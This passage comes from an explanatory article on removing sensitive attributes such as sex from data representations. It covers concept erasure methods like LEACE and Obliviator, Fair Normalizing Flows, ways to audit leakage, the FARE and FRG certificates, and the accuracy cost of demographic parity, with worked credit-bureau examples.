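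Because LEACE takes correlations into account, it can lose less than simple deletion. In an example from the paper, X₁ and S are independent and each is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and X₂ = X₁ + S. Deleting X₂ hides S with a mean squared error of 2. LEACE instead replaces X₂ with X₁, the best estimate of X₂ from the remaining variable, which reduces the error to 1.

If the encoder receives S, the smallest edit subtracts each group's average and adds the overall average. Belrose and colleagues call this Oracle LEACE. In the one-column example, Oracle LEACE aligns the group averages with an error of 1, while ordinary LEACE has to delete the only column, for an error of 6.

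### Limits of the linear guarantee

The aligned column satisfies the linear condition exactly, but an audit classifier can still identify the group 74 percent of the time using only the squared distance of each code from 1. That squared distance averages 1 in one group and 9 in the other.

Even a linear score can produce unequal decisions. Belrose and colleagues show that their condition gives every linear predictor the same average output in each group, but a bank turns scores into decisions with a threshold. If it approves everyone whose aligned code is above 2.57, it approves 6 percent of the narrow group and 30 percent of the wide one. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) also warns that a linear score can remain informative when the audit measures how well it ranks pairs of people. The usual guarantee of demographic parity for every buyer requires full independence, which equal averages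 don't provide.

Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on short biographies, using embeddings from the language model BERT. After erasure, logistic regression could not predict gender better than chance. The accuracy of a classifier that predicted each person's profession fell from 79.3 to 77.3 percent. The typical gap between men and women in true positive rates across all professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they refitted the classifier on the cleaned embeddings, the gap rose to 0.158 and accuracy to 78.1 percent. The figures after refitting matter more to a data owner, since buyers train their own classifiers on the data they receive.

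### Nonlinear erasure

Linear erasure can naturally be extended by applying it to many nonlinear features of the embedding. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) explains why earlier methods of this kind still leak information. Erasure stops classifiers that are linear in the chosen features, but not classifiers that combine those features nonlinearly. For example, if the features are a number and its square, equalizing their averages across the groups gives both groups the same mean and variance. One group could still form a bell curve while the other forms two separate clusters, and a classifier using other features could tell them apart.

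Akbari and colleagues therefore penalize dependence in the edited embedding itself. They use the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, which adds up the squared covariances between functions of the embedding and functions of S. With a suitable kernel, it is zero only if the two are independent. Their method, Obliviator, works in rounds:

1. It trains an encoder to lower the embedding's dependence on S while preserving its dependence on the original embedding, on the output of the previous round and, if available, on the task label.
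2. It looks for functions of the new embedding that depend strongly on this useful information and are uncorrelated with S. These functions form the input to the next round.

Obliviator removes information in small steps, which let the researchers trace how much useful information disappears as leakage falls. At every level of erasure they tested, it preserved task accuracy better than the methods they compared it with. Erasure also did less harm to embeddings from more capable language models, which separate gender from other information more cleanly.

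Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) worry that a flexible nonlinear edit may also damage unrelated information, so in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* they learn a projection that makes the groups' distributions match. A projection can only discard directions, so in the one-column example it would have to discard the whole column, whereas moving both groups to the barycentre preserves most of the variance.

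Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) return to the conditional decoder in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*. Their loss has only two terms, the squared reconstruction error and a kernel penalty on dependence between Z and S. They prove that if reconstruction is perfect and Z is independent of S, the code carries H(X|S) bits about the record, the most that any deterministic code independent of S can carry. On the biographies, their method preserved information about professions better than Obliviator did at the same level of leakage, even though only Obliviator used the profession labels in training.

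Simai and colleagues' theorem makes the strong assumptions that each record arises from S and a hidden factor independent of S, and that the record determines both. The second assumption excludes the one-column example, where even the best classifier often gets the group wrong. It may be closer to the truth for embeddings of biographies, which often make gender obvious. In a simulation, weak dependence between the hidden factor and S only slightly worsened the results.

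Simai and colleagues also state that training may not reach the conditions of the theorem. This is hard to check because a penalty computed from a sample can be close to zero while some dependence remains. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can block every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information, unless the designer knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, an embedding could contain S in encrypted form, and finding and removing it could be as hard as breaking the code. Real embeddings are unlikely to be that extreme, but the example shows why good results against known classifiers don't prove that S has been removed.

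### Fair Normalizing Flows

In *Fair Normalizing Flows*, Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev (2021) obtain a stronger guarantee by starting from estimates of each group's density. A normalizing flow is an invertible network whose effect on a density is easy to calculate. Their method trains a separate flow for each group to make the distributions of the groups' codes as similar as possible. Because the flows are invertible, anyone who knows the group can recover the original input exactly from its code.

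The density of a code follows from the density of the record behind it:

density of z in group s = density of the original record in group s ÷ stretch factor

The stretch factor measures how much the flow expands the space around a record. In the one-column example, the encoder 1 + 2X doubles every distance, so it halves the density.

Once both densities are known, the bureau can calculate the best possible audit classifier, which weights the groups equally and picks the one with the higher density at each code. Madras and colleagues proved that this classifier's score limits the gap in decisions that any buyer can produce. An adversarial method has to approximate the classifier by training one. Even with the calculated classifier, averaging its score over a finite sample adds some statistical error.

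The guarantee depends on how accurate the estimated densities are. Suppose the bureau believes that the wide group has a standard deviation of 2 when it is really 3. It would compute a barycentre with a standard deviation of 1.5, encode both groups to match it, and calculate that the codes leak nothing. But the wide group's codes would actually have a standard deviation of 2.25, and an audit classifier could identify the group 60 percent of the time.

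The triangle inequality limits how large such mistakes can be. Here, the error of an estimated density is the largest difference between the true and estimated probabilities of any set of records. An invertible flow doesn't change this difference, so the true score of the best audit classifier is at most the calculated score plus the errors for the two groups. In the example, the calculated score is 0 and the true score is 0.19, which is exactly the error in the wide group's density. The limit helps only if the bureau can bound the density errors, which becomes difficult for records with many columns.

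Matching the densities doesn't ensure that a buyer can interpret the codes. In the one-column example, the bureau could reverse the order of the wide group by sending 1 − ⅔(X − 2). The codes would still be independent of S, and each flow would still be invertible, but a high code would mean a high value in one group and a low value in the other. The best plain decoder would have an error of 5, compared with 2 for the mapping that moves records least. Ruling out such codes requires either a prediction task or a penalty on how far records move.

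*Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless used these flows for its experiments on tabular data, because most well-known methods had failed to remove the attribute.

A bound can also fail when new customers arrive. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* points out that bounds estimated on training data may be too low because of overfitting. Its program therefore tests each candidate model on data held back from training. If the test can't show, with the confidence the user chose, that the gap in decisions stays below the limit, the program returns no model. The proof assumes an ideal adversary, which the program can only approximate.

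### Computing the whole frontier

The barycentre bound gives the reconstruction fidelity that must be lost to remove the information completely, but a bureau may accept some leakage and want to know what it gains in return. Researchers have calculated frontiers that show the best accuracy possible in predicting a known outcome Y at each level of leakage. A trained network that falls well short of such a frontier could be improved on one measure without getting worse on the other.

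*Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (2020) describes which combinations of accuracy and leakage a code can achieve. For numerical outcomes, it derives the exact set of possible combinations and a formula for the best ones. For classification, it identifies only some of the possible combinations, so better ones may exist. It uses these results to show how far several published methods fall short of the optimum on real data.

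Sadeghi, Dehdashtian and Boddeti (2021), in *On Characterizing the Trade-off in Invariant Representation Learning*, replace the neural encoder with functions from a kernel space, so that the best trade-off can be computed exactly, along with the number of dimensions the code needs at each point. On an artificial example and two real datasets, common adversarial methods did not reach the computed frontier. This supports the earlier evidence that some of the apparent conflict comes from poor training rather than from the data.

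Their frontier is optimal only for measures of dependence similar to the Hilbert–Schmidt criterion, and the choice of measure can reverse the ranking of codes. In the one-column example, the aligned column scores perfectly on the gap between group averages and the code halfway to the barycentre does not, yet the halfway code is clearly better on audit accuracy.

Kozdoba, Perets and Mannor (2024) prove in *Efficient Fairness-Performance Pareto Front Computation* that optimal fair codes have a simple structure, which reduces the search for them to a small problem with finitely many values. Standard optimization software can then solve it, so there is no need to choose a type of encoder or train a representation. The result is a benchmark for any method, but only for the outcome used in the calculation. A bureau that doesn't know its buyers' tasks would have to repeat the calculation for each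 outcome it considers plausible, or use the barycentre bound, which doesn't require an outcome.

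## How can one tell whether the attribute was removed?

A calculated frontier shows how little a code could leak, but a bureau also needs to know how much its own code leaks. An audit classifier that predicts the sensitive attribute from the code proves a leak, but if every classifier the bureau tries fails, a better one might still succeed. Some methods offer a guarantee, but only by restricting the encoder or assuming that the bureau has found the strongest possible classifier.

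### The steps of an audit

A sound audit of the credit bureau's code has five steps:

1. Divide the customers into a training set, an audit set and a test set, keeping all records about one person together.
2. Train the encoder on the training set, then freeze it.
3. Encode the audit set and train several new classifiers to predict S from the codes. Include different kinds, such as logistic regression, decision trees and neural networks of various depths.
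4. Choose the best classifier using part of the audit set, then measure its accuracy on the test set.
5. Compare the result with guessing, and with similar classifiers trained on the original records.

Creager and colleagues checked their split code similarly, by freezing the encoder and training a neural network on codes from held-out data. The comparison with the original records matters because the classifiers' failure to predict sex from the codes means little if they can't predict it from the original records either.

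Detecting a small leak takes a large test set. With 500 women and 500 men, a classifier that only guesses has an average hit rate of 50 percent with a standard error of 1.6 points, so a result of 52 percent could easily be chance. With 10,000 of each, the standard error is about 0.35 points. Choosing the best classifier by its score on the test set inflates the result, and on the smaller test set the best of 20 independent guessers would score about 53 percent.

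### Unequal groups

Raw accuracy can hide a large leak when one group is much bigger than the other. Suppose women are 10 percent of the customers and the code has two values, a and b. The encoder assigns a to 80 percent of the men and 20 percent of the women, and b to everyone else. Out of 1,000 customers, 180 men and 80 women have code b. Men are the majority for both values, so the most accurate classifier predicts "man" for everyone. It is right 90 percent of the time, as it would be if the code leaked nothing. Yet a bank that approves only customers with code a approves 80 percent of the men and 20 percent of the women.

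Balanced accuracy, the average of the two groups' hit rates, exposes this leak:

| Classifier | Raw accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always "man" | 90% | 50% |
| "Man" for a, "woman" for b | 80% | 80% |

Doubling the best balanced accuracy and subtracting one gives 0.6, the gap in the bank's approval rates. The audit classifier should also weight both groups equally in training, as LAFTR's adversary does.

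An audit that reports raw accuracy should also report the majority-class rate, which is 90 percent here. *Fair Interpretable Representation Learning with Correction Vectors* (2022) measured leakage as the absolute difference between the two. When it used AUC instead, which doesn't depend on group sizes, the methods appeared to remove very little. For the Variational Fair Autoencoder, audit accuracy fell below the majority-class rate. The absolute difference counts this as leakage, although it may only mean that the audit classifier learned badly. *Fair Representation* (2021) reports balanced accuracy and uses a considerably stronger audit network than earlier work, because a stronger classifier gives a more accurate estimate of leakage.

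### Why defeating the adversary proves little

A representation may still contain information about the attribute even if an adversary predicts it no better than chance. The adversary may not have adapted quickly enough as the encoder changed during training, or the encoder may have encoded the information in a form that this particular network can't easily learn.

Gupta and colleagues found hidden information about the sensitive attribute in codes from existing adversarial methods. A new classifier with the same architecture as the adversary could not predict the attribute at all when trained on the original codes, but the same kind of classifier could when the codes were first rescaled with a standard preprocessing step. Rescaling adds no information, but it can enlarge a difference between groups, such as a thousandth of a unit, that was too small for a network to learn from in a limited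 number of steps. An audit should therefore rescale the codes before training its classifiers.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested adversarial removal on tweets. The tasks included predicting whether a tweet had contained a positive or a negative emoji and whether it had mentioned another user. They deleted the emojis and user names from the text beforehand. The sensitive attributes were the tweet author's race, gender and age band. An earlier project had inferred race from location and wording. The system had an encoder, a predictor and an adversary, but no decoder. All groups were equal in size, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

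After training, they froze the encoder and trained a new classifier with the same architecture as the adversary, on the same tweets:

| Task and attribute | New classifier, encoder trained without an adversary | New classifier, encoder trained with an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Emoji, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

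The adversary's own accuracy was around 50 percent in all four cases. Adversarial training had removed some of the information, but the adversary's accuracy did not show how much remained. Elazar and Goldberg then tried larger adversaries, heavier weights and several adversaries at once. In the emoji task, five adversaries lowered the accuracy of predicting race from 56.0 to 54.8 percent, but with ten the network could not learn the task. No setting worked best in every case, and none removed the attributes completely.

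*Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) found that logistic regression could still recover considerable information about sensitive attributes after adversarial training, though in most cases it recovered less as the adversary's weight increased.

### Testing on new people

The gender and age results from Twitter turned out to be less general than they seemed. The data came from only 436 users, with up to 1,000 tweets each, so a classifier could learn patterns peculiar to this sample. Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, repeated the experiment together with Elazar and tested the audit classifiers on other people's writing. These are the accuracies after adversarial training:

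| Test data | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|
| New authors from the same collection | 53.7% | 53.5% |
| A new sample of 100 Twitter authors | 52.6% | – |
| Another Twitter dataset | 50.7% | – |
| Blogs | 50.0% | 55.1% |
| Hotel reviews | 49.3% | 50.3% |
| Other social media | 48.3% | 50.2% |

Barrett and colleagues conclude that the original audit had not established a leak of gender or age beyond its own sample. Age on blogs is an exception in their results, and they did not retest race. Their test is also limited because it applies an old classifier to new text. A buyer with some labelled examples from blogs or reviews could train a new classifier on them and might do better. The bureau should therefore train and test its audit classifiers on different people, all from the population whose data it sells.

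### Eight methods under the same audit

The largest audit so far is *10 Years of Fair Representations*, in which Cerrato and colleagues tested eight methods on six datasets: Adult, COMPAS, German credit records, a bank's marketing data, and two sets of census records, from Alaska and Hawaii. For each method and dataset, they made 15 random splits of the data. In each split, they tried 100 settings with three-fold cross-validation and kept the one that predicted Y best. They then retrained the model at 11 removal weights from 0 to 1. Finally, they used automated software to search for the best classifier to predict S from each set of codes, and measured its performance on held-out records.

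This took about 225,000 model fits and 110,000 fits by the audit software. By these numbers, roughly 216,000 of the model fits were for tuning, and the software fitted about 14 audit models to each set of codes. Tuning for prediction alone may have disadvantaged some methods, since the best settings for prediction are not necessarily the best for removing the attribute.

Only the four methods with noisy or coarsely rounded codes removed most of the information at high weights. The four that did not were an adversarial network, a network with a distance penalty, a method built from invertible networks, and the 2013 clustering method. The software for the clustering method returned continuous codes without randomness, unlike the original paper's method as Cerrato and colleagues understand it.

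The eight methods performed about equally well when judged only by their decisions. On COMPAS, the adversarial network achieved the best balance of accuracy and equal decisions, but audits still found the sensitive attribute in its codes. Equal decisions on one task are therefore poor evidence that a code is safe to share for other tasks.

The theorem about deterministic networks explains part of this pattern, but it doesn't cover ReLU layers, which can merge different inputs. The adversarial network still leaked about as much with ReLU, whatever the removal weight. Training may be part of the reason. With a finite number of possible records, the true leakage of a deterministic code changes only when the network merges or separates records. Everywhere else its gradient is zero, so gradient descent can't use it to reduce the leakage.

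### Codes that an audit can't check

An audit can also fail when the code is deterministic. Suppose a code has a million equally common values, and each value belongs to only one sex, without any pattern. The code reveals every customer's sex, but an audit of 10,000 people covers only about 1 percent of the values. The classifier has to guess for the rest, so it is right only 50.5 percent of the time overall. A buyer with labels for several million people would do far better. *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations* (Gitiaux and Rangwala, 2020) uses a construction of this kind to prove that no audit works for every dataset if a deterministic encoder can produce too many different codes. Real codes usually have more of a pattern, because similar people tend to have similar codes.

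Adding normal noise to the code makes it easier to audit, because the codes of different people then overlap. Gitiaux and Rangwala analyse an auditor that estimates how densely each group's codes fill each region and picks the denser group. If decisions are allowed to differ by at most 1, this auditor underestimates the largest possible gap by an average of no more than

2 · exp(r²/2) · (1/√n₀ + 1/√n₁)

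Here r is the greatest length of a code before noise is added, divided by the noise's standard deviation, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of people in the two groups. With 10,000 people in each group, the limit is 0.07 if r is 1. If r is 3, it is 3.6, which is useless because a gap can't exceed 1. A useful guarantee therefore requires strong noise, which usually makes reconstruction worse.

### Looking for traces in rebuilt records

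An auditor can also look for S in the output of a decoder that receives the code but not S. If a classifier predicts S from the reconstructed records better than chance, then by the data processing inequality the code must contain information about S. A classifier's failure to predict S is weaker evidence that S was removed, because the decoder may drop information that the code contains.

Gitiaux and Rangwala used this approach in their experiments. They froze the decoder, which had no access to S, and trained four new layers on top of it to predict S. One dataset consisted of two spiral-shaped clouds of points, one for each group. The other was the DSprites images, with shape as S. The table gives the gap in positive predictions between groups, first as measured by the auditor used in training and then as measured by the new classifier. Each figure is the median of 100 runs:

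| Data and training method | Gap, training auditor | Gap, new classifier | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spirals, log-loss adversary | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| Spirals, adversary with equal group weights | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| Spirals, noisy code | 0.08 | 0.13 | 1.19 |
| DSprites, log-loss adversary | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| DSprites, adversary with equal group weights | 0.06 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
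| DSprites, noisy code | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.01 |

Both adversaries indicated almost complete removal when the codes still leaked a lot of information about the attribute. In plots of the decoded spirals, a person could easily tell the groups apart after adversarial training, but hardly at all with the noisy code. Noise made reconstruction much worse on the spirals, but on DSprites it reduced the leak without a visible increase in error.

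If the bureau sells rebuilt records, the audit classifiers should be trained on them. A classifier trained on the originals has learned only the original signs of group membership, so it may miss flaws that the decoder introduces, such as the artificial look of the edited faces from Fader Networks.

### Switching the attribute

With a conditional decoder, the auditor can rebuild each person twice, once with the true value of S and once with the other value. The example of two groups on a line shows what to expect if the decoder adds back the t·s that the encoder subtracted. Reconstruction is perfect at every t, but the effect of switching s is not the same:

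| Shift t | Change in the rebuilt record when s is switched | Audit accuracy on the code |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 84% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 69% |
| 1 | 2 | 50% |

If the decoder reconstructs records accurately but switching the attribute S doesn't change its output, the code must contain the differences between the groups. The auditor also has to check the reconstruction error, because switching S has no effect on a decoder that returns the average record for everyone.

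The code may still contain an unused copy of S even when switching causes a large change, so the auditor still has to train new classifiers on the code.

### When low reconstruction error is a warning

For a plain decoder, low error can prove that the code leaks before anyone trains an audit classifier. The barycentre bound, the lowest squared error possible without leakage, can be hard to compute for a wide table, but with two groups it is never lower than

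p · (1 − p) · (squared distance between the groups' average records)

where p is one group's share of the customers. The bureau only needs to compute two averages. If the decoder's squared error, summed over all columns, is below this number, the code reveals something about S.

In the hundred-feature example, where this number is 1 percent of the total variance, a plain decoder that loses only 0.5 percent must be using information about the group. An error of 3 percent would not show whether the attribute was removed, because both clean and leaky codes can have that error.

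The triangle inequality also limits how similar the two groups' rebuilt records can be. If the error is a quarter of the barycentre bound, the Wasserstein distance between them is at least half the distance between the groups' original records. None of this applies to a conditional decoder that receives each person's true S.

### Reconstruction error as a clue to the group

The size of a person's reconstruction error may itself reveal the sensitive attribute. Bingham, Arussy and Aran (2026), in *SOMtime the World Ain't Fair*, studied codes from models that had no fairness method and never received the attribute. They used self-organizing maps, which arrange prototype records on a grid. For each record, training finds the closest prototype and moves that prototype and its grid neighbours towards the record. The code consists of the closest prototype's grid position and its distance from the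 record. That distance is a reconstruction error because it measures how poorly the prototype approximates the record.

One experiment used answers to 22 questions about ethics and morals from the World Values Survey in five countries, with age withheld. No single answer had a correlation with age above 0.35, but the distance to the closest prototype had rank correlations with age of 0.52 to 0.85. In census data, the distance had rank correlations of 0.83 with age, 0.69 with income and 0.43 with capital gains, even though Bingham and colleagues had first removed the columns most correlated with each attribute. For five other methods, including principal components and autoencoders, the best linear combination of coordinates had a correlation of at most 0.44.

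The autoencoders were not necessarily safer. The largest one rebuilt the Canadian answers almost perfectly, so its code must have contained nearly all the information about age in those answers. Yet the best linear combination of the code's values had a correlation with age of only 0.42, which shows that a linear measure can miss much of this information.

The correlation of 0.85 in Canada needs confirmation. A distance computed without using anyone's age tracked age much better than a linear regression trained to predict it. But the Canadian map had about 194,000 prototypes for 4,018 respondents, and the correlation was measured on the same respondents used to train it. A test on new respondents would show whether the pattern is general. A bureau can easily check whether its own reconstruction errors differ between groups, and should do so before publishing them as a measure of data quality.

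### A certificate from a small set of codes

An audit tests particular classifiers, but buyers may use others. The guarantee from Fair Normalizing Flows covers every classifier, but it depends on accurate density estimates. *FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) avoids density estimates by limiting the encoder to a small number of codes. Its encoder is a decision tree that sorts customers by a series of questions, such as whether their income exceeds some amount. Everyone who reaches the same leaf gets the same code. Training chooses questions that separate the outcomes Y while keeping the groups evenly mixed within each leaf.

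With so few codes, no one has to train an adversary. The best possible classifier picks, for each leaf, the group that is more common there after adjusting for the groups' overall sizes. The only uncertainty comes from estimating the shares from a sample. The program calculates a confidence interval for each leaf, assumes the worst end of it, and combines the leaves into an upper limit on balanced accuracy. The certificate is twice that limit minus one. With 95 percent confidence, no classifier that uses only the code can produce a gap in positive decisions larger than the certificate.

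For example, suppose the groups are equal in size overall and every leaf splits 55–45 in one direction or the other. The true gap is then at most 10 percentage points. If each leaf has 200 people in the sample, an ordinary 95 percent interval for the larger share extends to about 62 percent, a gap of 24 points. With 20,000 people per leaf, it extends to less than 56 percent, a gap of about 11 points. The certificate is somewhat higher because the intervals for all leaves have to hold at once.

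On the Heritage Health data, with age as S, a classifier using one FARE code reached 79.3 percent accuracy. Its measured gap in decisions was 26.2 points, and the certificate was 39.1 points. Jovanović and colleagues then trained 24 other classifiers on the same code, half of them to be as unfair as possible. Some had a larger gap than the original classifier, but all stayed below the certificate.

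Certificates were much looser in tests on five later tasks. They ranged from 48 to 73 points when Jovanović and colleagues picked the most accurate code with a measured gap of at most 20 points. A certificate covers every possible use of the code, including a deliberate attempt to identify older patients, so it can be far higher than the gap on an ordinary task.

FARE does not train a decoder, but each code looks like a record, with the leaf's median for numerical columns and its most common value for the others. A bank's analysts could read it, but the tree is not optimized to keep it close to the original records.

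### A guarantee with a limit chosen in advance

FRG, the method in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, uses a flexible neural encoder and returns it only if it passes a test on held-out people. The test trains a separate adversary to predict S, then uses Student's t-test to calculate a confidence interval for the gap between the groups in the adversary's predictions. The encoder passes only if the whole interval is within the user's chosen limit.

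| | FARE | FRG |
|---|---|---|
| What it bounds | The gap in positive decisions for any classifier that uses only the code | The same gap |
| Who sets the limit | The program calculates it after training | The user chooses it before training |
| Assumptions about the data | Independent samples from the population that buyers will encounter | The same, and a sample large enough for the t-test |
| Assumption about the adversary | None | It is the best possible one |
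| Decoder | None | A conditional decoder helps train the encoder but plays no part in the guarantee |

FRG's weak point is its assumption about the adversary. Held-out data protect against an adversary that looks weak or strong by chance, but not against one that missed a leak. Upper bounds that don't need a trained adversary were also considered, but the paper reports that they are too loose to be practical.

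In experiments on three datasets, FRG was set to stay within the chosen limit with 90 percent probability. Over 20 runs for each limit, it did so at least 90 percent of the time and returned an encoder in at least 90 percent of runs. FARE also stayed within the limits, but its certificates were often several times larger than the limits. FRG tended to allow better predictions, especially when the limit was strict. These tests measured violations with trained classifiers, so a stronger classifier might have broken the limit.

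The bureau must not keep training new encoders until one passes. If the test wrongly accepts an unfair encoder 10 percent of the time, the chance of accepting at least one in ten independent attempts is 65 percent. FRG therefore stops after a single failed test.

Both guarantees cover anything a buyer computes from the code alone, including records that a decoder rebuilds with the same value of S for everyone, but not records rebuilt with each customer's true S.

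## Do later tasks benefit from a representation that is both faithful and uninformative?

A guarantee that a code hides the sensitive attribute is useful only if people can still make good predictions from the code. Removing the attribute loses some detail of the record, which reconstruction error measures. It also makes predictions worse when the outcome is more common in one group than in the other. A better decoder can reduce the loss of detail, but it can't change the difference in outcome rates between the groups.

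### The price of equal decisions

Suppose a bank wants to offer a credit card to the customers who would use it, who make up 30 percent of the men and 10 percent of the women. These shares are the groups' base rates. Demographic parity requires the bank to offer the card to the same share q of both groups. In a group with base rate π, at least |π − q| of the people then get the wrong decision. If q is below π, there are too few offers for everyone who would use the card, and if q is above π, some offers go to people who would not. Adding the error rates e₀ and e₁ of the two groups gives

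e₀ + e₁ ≥ |π₀ − q| + |π₁ − q| ≥ |π₀ − π₁|

This is the bound of Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*. For the credit card it works out as follows:

| Share of both groups offered the card | Minimum error, men | Minimum error, women | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| 20% | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| 30% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |

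The sum never falls below 20 points, so at least one group has an error rate of 10 percent or more. The overall error rate can still be small. If women are 10 percent of the customers and the bank offers the card to 30 percent of both groups, the minimum overall error is 2 percent, all of it among women. As with reconstruction, minimizing the average error shifts the error onto the smaller group.

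No decoder can avoid this loss of accuracy, because the proof uses only the base rates and the bank's decisions. The bound holds for any decisions that satisfy demographic parity, whether the bank bases them on the original records, a code that reveals something about sex, or a code that reveals nothing about it. With a conditional decoder and each customer's sex, the bank could rebuild the records and might predict perfectly, but it would then violate parity by offering the card to 30 percent of the men and 10 percent of the women. The bound also applies to other ways of reaching parity, such as adjusting a classifier's thresholds, so it is an argument against demanding parity here rather than against representations in particular.

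Allowing a gap in offer rates lowers the minimum sum of the errors by the size of that gap. If the rates may differ by 5 points, the errors sum to at least 15 points instead of 20. Zhao and Gordon also give a version for codes, in which the score of the best possible adversary replaces the gap in decisions. An adversary with a balanced accuracy of 55 percent has a score of 0.1, which lowers the minimum from 20 points to 10.

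### Good reconstruction with bad predictions

Reconstruction error is a poor guide to how much accuracy later tasks lose. In the hundred-feature example, equalizing the group averages loses only 1 percent of the variance. Suppose a buyer wants to predict whether the sum of the features is positive, which is true for 84 percent of one group and 16 percent of the other. With the original records, the buyer can predict this without error. After the averages are equalized, the two groups' error rates must sum to at least 68 percentage points, and the buyer can do no better than misclassifying 34 percent of each group. Another buyer, whose outcome depends only on a direction in which the groups do not differ, loses no accuracy.

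McNamara and colleagues prove a link between reconstruction and later tasks. If a decision rule never changes a person's chance of approval by more than the distance the record moves, then applying the rule to cleaned records raises its risk by at most the average reconstruction error. They define risk as the average difference between the chance of approval and the chance of a good outcome. This is useful to a bureau because the result covers every such rule, including rules for tasks the bureau doesn't know about. But the bound can be too loose to help when a table has many features. Equalizing the hundred-feature groups moves each record by a distance of 1, so the theorem allows the risk to rise by 1, the largest increase possible. The rule in the example also fails the theorem's condition, because it jumps from refusal to approval at zero.

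### When removal improves predictions

Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, show why removing the attribute can't make a model more accurate by stopping it from relying on stereotypes when new customers resemble the old ones. They call removal effective if ordinary training would have stored information about S. Ideal training stores such information only if it helps to predict Y, so effective removal always deletes something useful unless the relationship between S and Y has changed by the time the model is used.

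Jones and colleagues tested this with 660 training runs on chest X-rays, skin photographs and retinal images, covering eleven combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute. When the test data resembled the training data, adversarial removal either lowered accuracy or left it about the same for both groups.

They then damaged the training data for one group, by dropping some of its cases, corrupting its images or corrupting its labels, and tested on undamaged data. Removal helped that group when its images were corrupted and the attribute was easy to predict from an image. It helped little with the other two kinds of damage. Where the attribute was hard to predict, removal substantially reduced both groups' accuracy, perhaps because the signs of the attribute and of the disease were harder to separate.

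This matters for a bureau that wants removal because it distrusts its historical labels. Some errors measured against biased labels may be corrections, so the 20-point minimum could overstate the harm. But the experiments with corrupted labels give little reason to expect removal to correct the labels that are wrong.

### Seven tasks with and without removal

Parikh and colleagues ran the most direct test of how removing information affects predictions. They used five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks, detecting edema (fluid in the lungs) and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). They did 1,800 runs on the tabular data with Fair Normalizing Flows at various strengths, and 60 runs on the X-rays.

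For their main results, Parikh and colleagues altered the data by deleting half of the positive cases from one group. In the tabular datasets this was the group with the lower base rate, and in the X-rays it was women. On Adult, the deletion lowered the share of women in the training data with high incomes from 11 to 6 percent, while the share for men was 31 percent. Each cell below gives the results for ordinary training, removal, and removal within each outcome class, in that order. The audit AUC measures how well the best of several new classifiers ranks people by S.

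| Data | AUC for the task | Audit AUC for S | Demographic parity gap | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.89 / 0.79 / 0.86 | 0.93 / 0.58 / 0.62 | 0.40 / 0.04 / 0.17 | 0.28 / 0.40 / 0.08 |
| Dutch census | 0.90 / 0.71 / 0.89 | 0.77 / 0.52 / 0.68 | 0.30 / 0.01 / 0.27 | 0.05 / 0.31 / 0.03 |
| US communities and crime | 0.85 / 0.67 / 0.85 | 0.79 / 0.55 / 0.74 | 0.43 / 0.05 / 0.40 | 0.20 / 0.28 / 0.28 |
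| Taiwan credit | 0.75 / 0.68 / 0.75 | 0.63 / 0.52 / 0.54 | 0.07 / 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.08 / 0.14 / 0.01 |
| COMPAS | 0.71 / 0.64 / 0.69 | 0.68 / 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.21 / 0.02 / 0.10 | 0.15 / 0.11 / 0.04 |
| X-rays, edema | 0.84 / 0.83 / 0.83 | 0.98 / 0.62 / 0.60 | 0.15 / 0.01 / 0.05 | 0.10 / 0.05 / 0.02 |
| X-rays, cardiomegaly | 0.85 / 0.84 / 0.84 | 0.98 / 0.64 / 0.62 | 0.13 / 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.09 / 0.05 / 0.01 |

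Removal nearly eliminated the demographic parity gap on every dataset. On the tabular data it also lowered the AUC by 0.07 to 0.19, and on four of the five datasets it widened the equalized-odds gap. The credit card example shows how equal offer rates can widen that gap. Suppose the bank offers the card to 20 percent of each group and otherwise makes no mistakes. Every woman who would use the card gets an offer, but only two thirds of the men who would use it do. A perfect predictor would have no equalized-odds gap.

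The result for Adult depends heavily on the decision threshold. Parikh and colleagues chose the thresholds that best separated positive from negative cases in the validation data. With the usual threshold of 0.5, removal instead reduced the equalized-odds gap on Adult from 0.39 to 0.06, because the classifier predicted a high income for very few people of either sex. On the Dutch data, removal widened the gap at both thresholds.

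The Zhao and Gordon bound explains only part of the lost accuracy. In the unaltered Dutch data, 33 percent of the women and 63 percent of the men had a high-level occupation, so the bound puts the minimum sum of the two groups' error rates at about 30 points. After removal, the sum was 70. The rest comes from the difficulty of the task, the choice of threshold and whatever other information the encoder destroyed.

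Removal also made the same score mean different things for different groups. If the bank gives men and women the same distribution of predicted probabilities, averaging 20 percent, its predictions are on average 10 points too low for men and 10 points too high for women. On the Dutch data, the gap between the groups in this kind of error doubled from 0.22 to 0.44.

### Why the X-rays lost so little

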